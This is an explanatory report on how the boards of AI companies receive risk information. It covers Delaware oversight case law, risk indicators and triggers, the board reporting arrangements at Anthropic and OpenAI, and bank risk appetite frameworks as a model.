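# Standardized risk reporting and leading indicators for the boards of AI companies

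## Why directors depend on reports, and the terms the reports use

Standardized risk reporting gives a company's directors the same set of risk figures, in the same form, on a fixed schedule, so that they can compare quarters and ask about any changes. Banks, refineries and airlines each developed a version of it, usually after something went badly wrong. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems particularly need it because their directors are responsible for work that could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, yet see very little of that work themselves. Because accident counts come too late to prevent the accidents they include, much of the subject concerns leading indicators, which measure the condition of a company's safeguards before any harm occurs.

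### What a board can decide

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive and other senior managers run it. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board of every Delaware corporation manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most here. A majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can act for the board. The board may also give nearly all of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, or give a committee a narrower task. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Shareholders can usually remove directors with or without cause.

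The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in its principles of corporate governance that a board use this authority to guide strategy and budgets, decide which risks the company will accept and how much of each, oversee how managers handle them, and choose the chief executive, replacing that person if necessary. Replacing the chief executive is the most drastic of these powers, and OpenAI's directors used it in November 2023 when they dismissed Sam Altman. Employees and investors revolted, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

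A board's power to stop the release of an AI model is less certain. Directors could in principle order it, since managers work under their direction. But Delaware law requires the board itself to authorize only the largest corporate acts, such as mergers, changes to the capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. A model release would not ordinarily be one of these, so officers decide it unless the company's own rules reserve the decision to the board or give the board a veto.

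### Why they know mainly what managers tell them

Outside directors usually work part-time and often sit on other boards. The OECD observes that non-executive directors, those who are not also managers, typically have less access to information than key managers. It suggests letting them speak directly to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and take independent advice at the company's expense. *How Boards Can Be Better*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses the term "information asymmetry" for the difference between what management knows and what it presents to the board.

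The gap between what managers and directors know may grow as a board becomes more independent of management. *Boards of Directors Independence and Information Asymmetry* found greater information asymmetry at companies with more independent boards. The evidence is indirect because the paper used measures such as errors in analysts' forecasts and the spread between the buying and selling prices of a company's shares, which reflect how opaque a company is to outsiders more than what managers show directors. Opaque companies may also simply appoint more independent directors.

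*Accountability processes in boardrooms* (2016), a conceptual paper on how managers and non-executive directors share knowledge, argues that information asymmetry between the two groups is necessary for an effective board. That is plausible up to a point, because a director who knew everything the managers knew would be doing the managers' job and would have trouble judging it from outside. The difficulty is choosing which facts managers must report to the board.

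The Delaware Code fully protects directors when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers. The protection is sensible because no part-time director could check everything, but it also means that directors face little legal risk for honestly believing a report that turns out to be wrong.

AI companies have another barrier, because some of the material their staff handle could cause harm if it leaked. This report calls such material sensitive artifacts. The clearest case is model weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training and make up the working model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, outside the company's monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Details of training methods could save a rival or a hostile government a great deal of work. Transcripts from a test of whether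 a model can help make a pathogen may contain instructions for making one, and notes on a safeguard's weak points show how to get round it.

Companies therefore try to limit this material to the few employees who need it, because each additional person with access is another account a thief could break into. Directors are poor candidates for access because they work elsewhere, travel with their papers, and seldom need the raw material to make decisions. The restriction is reasonable, but it takes away directors' usual way of checking a report they doubt. A director of a food company who distrusts a hygiene report can inspect the plant or hire a laboratory. At an AI company, a director may lack permission to read the test transcripts, and so may any outside adviser the board would like to hire.

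### The duty of oversight

Directors cannot watch everything, so courts have had to decide how hard directors must try to learn what is happening in their companies. For a long time, Delaware required little of them. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to detect wrongdoing by employees.

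Allen (1996), Chancellor of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company-law disputes, read that rule narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, had paid doctors under consulting and research agreements, and some of those doctors prescribed or recommended its services. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs. After a four-year investigation, the company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid governments and private parties about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise.

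Allen reasoned that a board cannot supervise without relevant and timely information. He added that the Delaware Supreme Court had recently been taking the board's role more seriously, and that federal sentencing guidelines now offered lighter penalties to companies with compliance programs, an incentive no sensible director would ignore. Directors must therefore try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system that they judge adequate to bring important matters to their attention in the ordinary course of business.

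Allen nonetheless put the chance of a finding against the directors as very low. Caremark had an audit and ethics committee, an internal audit plan and an ethics manual, and its outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, had found no material weakness in its controls in February 1993. (According to a later indictment, payments to one Minneapolis doctor, over $1.1 million in all, continued through that year.) Allen was approving a settlement and there had been no trial, so nobody was held liable under his account of the duty at the time. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted that account as its own standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). *2024 Caremark Developments*, a review of more recent cases from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, restates that a board can breach the duty either by putting no reporting system in place at all or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it.

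In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), then Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, considered a board that appeared to have no reporting system. The company was Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. The facts come from a shareholder's complaint and the company records he obtained, and the court took them as true to decide whether he could sue.

Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Managers received the results, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no discussion of them. In April 2014 the company had further listeria results and three tests for coliform bacteria far above the legal limits, while the directors heard about a good report from the Texas environmental regulator. In September they heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. Blue Bell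 began a limited recall in February 2015, and the board first discussed the problem two days later. By April 20 the company had recalled all its products. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three of them died.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, government inspections and an outside laboratory, and its managers reported to the board on operations, so that court thought the shareholder was really complaining about how well an existing system had worked. Strine and his colleagues disagreed because the manuals and inspections were management's work. The board itself had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to send it safety reports, even though food safety was "essential and mission critical" to the company. Strine also pointed out that managers are likely to discuss some operational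 issue at every board meeting of any company, so the duty would be meaningless if such reports satisfied it. Strine's court let the shareholder go on to gather evidence but did not find any director liable.

Strine also wrote that the court was not examining how effective a reporting system had been, only whether the board had made a good-faith effort to have one. Judges had dismissed the claims in three earlier cases that he cites because each board had some system for hearing about risk. The company in *Stone v. Ritter* had paid $50 million in fines over its employees' failures under bank secrecy law, General Motors customers had suffered injuries and deaths, and Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. The General Motors shareholders argued only that the company's system should have been better. A 2023 ruling, summarized in Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation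 Report*, limited such claims to "extreme events". Allen had already left the level of detail to directors' business judgment, and had accepted that no system would stop every breach of the law or prevent managers from sometimes misleading the board. A director could therefore satisfy the duty with regular, good-faith reports that contain little useful information.

Courts have also applied the duty mostly to legal compliance, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. The duty can cover safety, though, as Boeing's shareholders brought a successful claim of this kind over aircraft safety in 2021. In *Red Flags Everywhere!*, the law firm Morrison Foerster tells directors that the same expectations apply to AI and advises regular reports, often quarterly, with explicit routes for passing problems upward. Its advice is for companies that use AI in their business. A company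 whose main product is the model looks more like Blue Bell, which sold little besides ice cream.

### The terms, in an ice cream plant

The law gives directors a reason to demand reports but almost no guidance on what the reports should contain. That guidance has to come from the vocabulary of professional risk managers, which is explained here using the example of an ice cream plant. The plant and its figures in the table are invented.

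| Term | Meaning | In the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging indicator | A count or rate of harmful events that have already happened | Customers who fell ill this year |
| Leading indicator | A measure of the condition of safeguards before harm occurs | Share of scheduled cleanings that staff completed on time |
| Key risk indicator (KRI) | A measurable signal that stands in for the level of a risk | Share of surface swabs that test positive for listeria |
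| Key control indicator (KCI) | A measurable signal of how well a safeguard works | Share of contaminated surfaces that test clean after one disinfection |
| Trigger | A value at which managers must give a warning or start a review | 1% of swabs positive |
| Limit | A value the company must not pass | 3% of swabs positive, at which point the line stops |
| Near miss | An event in which a safeguard failed, or faced a real test, but serious harm did not follow | Staff find listeria in a batch that is still in the warehouse |
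| Escalation | The rule for who must hear of a problem, and how fast | Past the trigger, the plant manager within a day; past the limit, the chief executive at once and the board within two days |

The limits should come from a risk appetite statement, in which the board approves how much of each kind of risk the company will accept. The board report is a regular document in which managers compare the latest readings with those limits, explain the readings and ask for any decisions they need.

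These labels can overlap because "leading" and "lagging" describe when a measurement comes, while KRI and KCI describe what it measures. The disinfection figure, for example, is both a KCI and a leading indicator. Timing matters because a plant can go for years without a sick customer while its swabs get steadily worse. Process engineers took this kind of pattern much more seriously after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. One positive swab may be bad luck, but Blue Bell's laboratory reported positives on consecutive samples in 2014, and the shareholder argued that this showed the company's cleaning was not getting rid of the bacteria. In the table's terms, the KRI was high and the KCI was poor, and neither reached the board.

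Regulators had set limits for Blue Bell, at least for coliform, but the company lacked escalation. Test results went far past the legal limit, and nobody had the job of telling the directors. Near misses need the same care. Managers can present a contaminated batch caught in the warehouse as proof that testing works, but somebody should also ask how the bacteria got into it.

### Capability evaluations and thresholds

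A capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous. Testers start from a harm, such as an amateur making a known pathogen or an intruder breaking into a company's network. They turn it into tasks they can score, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, or finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. They run the model on those tasks many times, often with extra tools and in a version that does not refuse, because they want to know what it could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. They then compare its score with a reference, such as the score of human experts on the same tasks.

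A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or reconsider whether to continue. Companies tend to define it in real-world terms, such as meaningful help to a person with modest training who wants to make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so companies use an evaluation score as a key risk indicator (KRI). A low score may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly or allowed it too few attempts, and a high score on written questions does not establish that an amateur could do the work in a laboratory. The OECD advises that where a company relies on complex risk models, directors should know the models' possible shortcomings. This applies to evaluations too, because a director can do little with a score unless the testers explain how hard they tried to raise it.

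Staff test a model only at intervals, and its abilities grow in between, so its score can pass a limit before anyone is warned. A trigger, which is a lower score that sets off a warning, protects against this if it is set low enough. Call the limit *L*, and let *g* be the largest rise in score that the company expects between one test and the next. If the trigger is at *L* − *g* or lower, a model that scores below it cannot reach the limit by the next test unless its score rises by more than *g*, so the warning comes at least one test early. With a limit of 60 and a largest expected rise of 15, the trigger should be 45 or lower. A trigger of 50 would be too high, because a model could score 49 without setting off a warning and then score 64 on the next test. The company estimates *g* from earlier models, and a new model may improve faster than any of them did.

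## What the boards of AI companies are told today

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model. The companies differ in when directors hear of the decision and what directors can do about it. Anthropic publishes redacted versions of the main safety reports it gives directors, but neither company makes public everything its directors receive. Outsiders have to piece the arrangements together from company policies, a legal agreement and, since October 2026, Anthropic's share prospectus.

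### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on July 8. It addresses California's AI safety law in a separate document, the Anthropic Frontier Compliance Framework. The nearest thing to a board report under the voluntary policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some redactions. Each report covers how Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe, the results of its capability evaluations, its safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any goals it missed and safeguards it changed since the last report.

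Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and other staff criticize it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

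Including the criticism is a good rule because it shows directors what Anthropic's own experts objected to, which a summary by managers could easily leave out. But directors see the objections after the decision, so a director who agrees with them has to persuade the board to reverse something the company may already have done.

In one case, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic may conclude that AI companies together are imposing a high level of risk, but still argue for going ahead because its own models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Approval is required if that argument plays a major role in the decision. The extra check makes sense because every company can make the same argument at the same time, each using the others as its excuse. The phrase "major role" is a weak point, because the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible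 for interpreting the policy and so has a large say in whether their own decision needs approval.

| What Anthropic must send | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, the decision based on it, and staff criticism | Board and Trust | Promptly after approval, so every three to six months |
| Updates on reports that someone may have broken the policy, whether or not the reports proved true | Board | Quarterly |
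| Notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | Board | Promptly |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving safeguards | Board, Trust and all full-time staff | No fixed interval |
| Briefings on model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses | Trust | "Regularly" |

The last row shows that Anthropic commits to briefing the Trust regularly on training and evaluations but makes no matching commitment to the board. Directors may well get such briefings in practice, but the written policy gives the Trust, which elects directors, a firmer claim to this information than the directors have.

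The schedule can also leave a new model out of the Risk Reports for months. If Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on March 1 that covers its models as of February 1, and releases a new model on February 10, the next report could come as late as September 1, almost seven months after the release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at release if the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. But the rules for sending papers to directors apply to the Risk Reports, so the policy does not guarantee that directors see these separate analyses before the public does.

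Directors do not choose the tests used to measure how dangerous a model is. Anthropic explained in October 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a fair reason, but when the tests change between reports, a director cannot tell whether a higher score means a more dangerous model or an easier test unless managers explain how the tests differ.

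### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer's six listed duties are to propose changes to the policy, approve decisions to develop or release models, check major contracts against the policy, oversee how the company carries out the policy (including whether it provides enough resources), handle reports of violations, and decide what the policy means.

That is a lot of authority for one person, and some of the duties conflict. An officer who approved a release may later have to investigate a complaint about it. Anthropic has some protections against this. Staff can report a problem, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one director. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

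In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder can probably stand up to a chief executive more easily than a hired risk manager. But he also has far more money at stake if a release is delayed.

### The Trust and the board's safety committee

Anthropic's unusual ownership structure determines who can act on a worrying report. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26 before its shares began trading on November 19, describes the Trust as an independent group of financially disinterested trustees. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Trust can therefore choose four directors and the founders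 three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that trustees who lost confidence in him would have to elect directors willing to remove him. Even then, the founders and employees together may be able to overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

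He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined them in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. People with these backgrounds can judge whether a decision followed from the evidence, but they would find it harder to notice that testers had underestimated a model by prompting it badly.

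Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A Reuters story carried by KSL names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic manager, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists both among the directors the Trust elected. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which does not mention the committee, every document goes to the full board. A two-person committee can read a Risk Report more closely than a full board would, but Narasimhan's time is limited because he also runs Novartis.

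Managers also have a strong position on the board. Its chair is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", and the company has used the resulting exemption to put her on the committee that handles director nominations. Outside directors who want to raise something without managers present would usually go to the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

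According to loops, in early October one of the Trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break ties. If the other six directors had split evenly over a Risk Report that needed their approval, he could have broken the tie in favor of a report he had already approved, though the Trust would still have had to agree. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the listing.

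Readers of the prospectus disagree about who can stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing shows who can pause one, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Stokel-Walker finds the final say unclear, and quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board. The policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, except where the argument rests largely on competitors. The directors could still intervene under their general authority over managers, but they would have to do so on their own initiative.

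Under the Delaware cases, Anthropic's directors look fairly safe from liability. Their board has a safety committee, a schedule and a reporting rule, all of which Blue Bell's board lacked, and the good-faith test does not depend on whether reports arrive in time to change anything.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards under the framework. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

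The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It began as an advisory body and became much more powerful in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the committee, which is part of the foundation, could require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

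Delaware law does not provide this kind of veto by itself. The veto is also broader than the approval Anthropic's directors give, because it does not depend on how managers argue their case. The committee can stop a release just because it thinks the thresholds are wrong, but it has to know about the release and understand it early enough to act.

OpenAI has described in general terms what the committee receives. In September 2024 it said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and that the committee would get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework added that the committee could review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, said that the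 committee's chair could observe meetings of the commercial company's board and would receive its information on AI safety.

This gives the committee access to a lot of information, as long as it knows what to ask for. OpenAI did not define a "major" release or say how often it would make the "regular" reports, whereas Anthropic sets an interval for its Risk Reports. Managers could therefore leave out a release they considered minor without breaking any promise.

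The committee is also not fully independent, because many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, doubts that such directors can easily ignore the potential profits. OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, off the commercial board. In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who observes the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

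Christiano brings technical knowledge that a part-time committee usually lacks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% chance over the next year, and 15% over three years, that rapidly improving AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He called these numbers subjective beliefs and did not claim a precise model behind them. He also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI, like any developer, by behavior and results they can verify.

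### The 2023 dispute over information

When OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, they said that he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with them.

One of those directors, Helen Toner, gave more detail in an interview on The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to tell how well the processes were working. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events.

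OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to it, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner complained that directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety. A board can lose trust in a chief executive over safety reports without believing any particular product is dangerous. The review does count against the popular story that the directors had discovered an alarming new model.

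The ChatGPT launch shows how a dispute over what a board was told can start without anyone lying. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a kind of model that was already available to developers, and managers could have honestly thought it too small to mention to the board. A written rule on which launches must go to the board beforehand would have removed that excuse or made it clear that Altman had broken the rule. When staff and investors demanded his return, the directors had no record of a broken rule to point to, and their statement that he was "not consistently candid" persuaded few of them.

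### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers promise their directors much less in their safety frameworks. Microsoft came closest in its February 2025 framework. Executives in charge of its AI governance program, or their delegates, decide whether to release a model, and the whole process is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft did not specify what the board would receive or when.

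Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. These councils are part of management, so the directors of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, learn of an approval only if someone passes it on. Meta's framework from the same month left release decisions to senior leaders. In August 2025 xAI planned to name "risk owners" inside the company, each responsible for particular risks.

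All three companies may well brief their boards on AI risk, but their frameworks don't entitle directors to these briefings or give outsiders a way to tell if the briefings stop.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies, including all six discussed here. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion as a percentage, with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

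The criteria fall under four headings. One of them, governance, covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, risk culture and openness. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" for each heading, roughly the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion.

| Heading | Median score | Peer ceiling |
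|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Governance has the widest gap between the typical company and the ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas parts of AI risk analysis are still new. If so, governance should be the easiest part to improve, since steps such as appointing a risk officer don't require a scientific breakthrough.

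Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues add that in many frameworks it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

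The scores reflect what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. A large listed company, for example, may have a capable audit department that its AI safety framework doesn't mention. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so a company could score badly just because it manages risk differently. The study predates Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

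Several companies already measured their risk against their competitors', and Stelling and colleagues warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic's rewrite now openly allows such comparisons, with the board and the Trust as the check on them.

To make that check, directors would need to know how much risk is too much, but every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so a director reading an evaluation score would have no agreed figure to compare it with.

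## How banks turn a board's tolerance for risk into limits

Directors of a large bank can usually compare each risk reading with an agreed figure, which directors of AI companies lack. The bank's managers and directors arrive at that figure in steps, starting with how much the whole bank could afford to lose and ending with a limit on what one department may do. Regulators wrote these steps down after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The standard definitions come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators.

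### From capacity to limits

A bank first estimates its risk capacity, the most risk it can take with its present resources before it breaks a constraint. The main constraint is usually the minimum capital that regulators require it to hold. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank then chooses its risk appetite, the amount of risk within that capacity that it is willing to take to carry out its business plan. A sensible board sets the appetite below the capacity in case the capacity estimate is wrong.

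The risk appetite statement sets out in writing how much risk the bank will accept. Its quantitative measures express risk relative to earnings, capital or liquidity (the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time). A board might say that the bank should lose no more than $2 billion in a severe recession. The qualitative statements explain why the bank takes some risks and avoids others, and cover matters that are hard to quantify, such as reputation and money laundering. The Financial Stability Board wants some boundary or indicator even for these matters. A bank that says it has no appetite for money laundering could track how many of its high-risk customers are overdue for an identity check.

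The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer draft the statement, and the board approves it. At some banks, senior managers approved the statement and directors only "noted" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who approved the statement themselves tended to understand it better, and it advises supervisors to read board minutes for signs that directors rubber-stamped managers' proposals.

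The bank then uses limits to divide its risk appetite among its businesses and types of risk. Each limit has to be measurable and should rest on assumptions about the future as well as current figures. Banks therefore rely on stress tests, which estimate their losses in a hypothetical disaster such as a deep recession. A bank can also have too many limits, because each one costs money to monitor and takes up directors' attention.

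The Financial Stability Board allows banks to consider market practice when they set limits, but not to base them strictly on what their peers do or simply adopt the legal maximum. Copying peers could lower standards at every bank at once, and AI companies face the same danger when they measure their risk against their rivals'.

Under the principles, managers should act on exposures that are close to a limit as well as those that exceed it. The principles do not mention triggers by name, but a trigger is the simplest way to define "close".

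### Who watches the limits

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, adopted "heightened standards" for large banks in 2014. They are guidelines, but the OCC can take action against a bank that falls short. They divide responsibility for managing risk among three groups, commonly called the three lines of defense. Front line units, such as the lending and trading businesses, take the risks and report on their own limits at least quarterly. An independent risk unit checks the whole bank against its risk appetite statement and reports to the board or its risk committee at least quarterly, and more often if risks are changing fast. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. The board or its risk committee reviews the risk appetite statement at least once a year.

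The standards protect the risk unit's independence. No executive from a front line unit may oversee it. Its head, the chief risk executive, ranks one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to directors. The board or its risk committee must approve the chief risk executive's appointment, removal and pay.

The risk unit should also tell directors about significant cases where it disagrees with the chief executive about a risk, or where the chief executive fails to hold the businesses to the rules. Otherwise, managers would tend to settle their differences first and send the board one agreed view. Anthropic's rule that staff criticism must accompany each Risk Report has a similar purpose, but the bank rule also covers disagreements that arise between reports.

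When a business exceeds a limit, the bank should follow a procedure it wrote beforehand. The OCC expects the procedure to rank breaches by severity and to specify when and how to inform the board, the managers concerned, the risk unit, the auditors and the OCC itself. Someone has to explain in writing how the bank resolved the breach or will resolve it. The people responsible should face consequences that depend on how large the breach was and whether it had happened before.

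The Financial Stability Board's principles require the chief risk officer to promptly escalate to the board any material breach of a limit that could push the bank past its overall risk appetite. Directors therefore do not hear about every breach immediately, and a bank that defines "material" narrowly can follow the rule and still leave them uninformed.

### A limit, a trigger and three quarterly readings

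Suppose an invented bank has $12 billion of capital and must hold at least $9 billion. It can lose $3 billion before it breaks the requirement, so $3 billion is its risk capacity. The board decides that the bank should lose no more than $2 billion in a severe recession, which it defines in detail. It then divides the $2 billion into limits:

| Business | Largest loss allowed in the recession scenario |
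|---|---|
| Home loans | $800 million |
| Commercial property loans | $600 million |
| Other business loans | $400 million |
| Held in reserve by the board | $200 million |

The figures add up because each one is a loss in dollars in the same imagined recession.

The risk unit calculates the loss on commercial property by multiplying the amount lent by the share the bank would lose in the recession. It expects this figure to rise by no more than $100 million in a quarter, so it sets the trigger $100 million below the limit, at $500 million.

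| Quarter | Amount lent | Share lost in the recession | Loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8.0 billion | 5.5% | $440 million | Below trigger |
| Second | $8.5 billion | 6.0% | $510 million | Past trigger |
| Third | $8.6 billion | 7.5% | $645 million | Past limit |

In the first quarter the board sees one line among many, marked as within its limit, and managers ask for nothing.

In the second quarter, the same line comes with a warning, and the loss has risen by $70 million. The accompanying explanation is that about $27 million of the rise comes from new lending and about $43 million from falling property values, which reduce what the bank would recover from borrowers who default. Managers propose to slow new lending, but a director could point out that this addresses only the smaller cause.

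In the third quarter managers keep their promise, and the amount lent barely grows, adding only $6 million to the loss. But property values keep falling, which adds another $129 million and puts the business over its limit. The chief risk officer tells the board immediately instead of waiting for its next meeting. The notice also shows that the bank as a whole would lose $1,585 million, including $610 million on home loans and $330 million on other business loans. That total is still within the bank's appetite.

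The board could now order the business back under its limit. At the current loss rate, that means cutting loans from $8.6 billion to $8.0 billion, and selling $600 million of property loans in a falling market would probably cost the bank money. It could instead raise the limit to $700 million and take the extra $100 million from its reserve, which the Financial Stability Board accepts if the total stays within the agreed appetite. Or it could keep the limit and allow the breach until a fixed date. Any of these can be reasonable, but if the board raises the limit after every breach, the limit no longer restricts the bank's risk.

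The trigger should also be reviewed, because the loss rose by $135 million in one quarter and the risk unit had thought it could rise by at most $100 million. If the largest expected rise is now $135 million, the trigger should be no higher than $465 million.

The directors followed all of this without reading any borrower's file. They needed a total, a reason for the change and a choice to make, none of which revealed confidential customer information.

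### Whether the figures are right

Limits are of little use if the bank cannot work out its own exposures. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, explains in its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) that during the global financial crisis many banks could not fully, quickly and accurately add up their exposures or find where these were concentrated. One reason is that the parts of a large bank often keep records in separate systems. If a major trading partner looks likely to fail, staff may have to collect figures from every system before they know how much the bank would lose.

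The Committee's answer, usually known by its document number, BCBS 239, has eleven principles for banks. Four of them matter most to a director:

| Principle | What the bank should be able to do | A question about the property loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Produce reliable figures, mostly by automated means so that there are fewer errors | Did anyone copy the loan values by hand? |
| Completeness | Capture all material risks across the group, and break them down by business, region and so on | Do the figures include loans made by a foreign subsidiary? |
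| Timeliness | Produce up-to-date figures fast enough for the risk in question, and faster in a crisis | Did the third reading take four days or six weeks? |
| Clarity | Report in a form that is easy to understand but full enough to support a decision | Does the report separate new lending from falling property values? |

The Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 239* notes that the Basel Committee pairs accuracy with integrity, which means that nobody has altered or manipulated the data without authority. Data with integrity can still be inaccurate, and a figure may look precise even after someone has tampered with it.

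The principles can conflict. A bank that must report within hours may have to use estimates, because waiting for complete and accurate figures could make the report too late.

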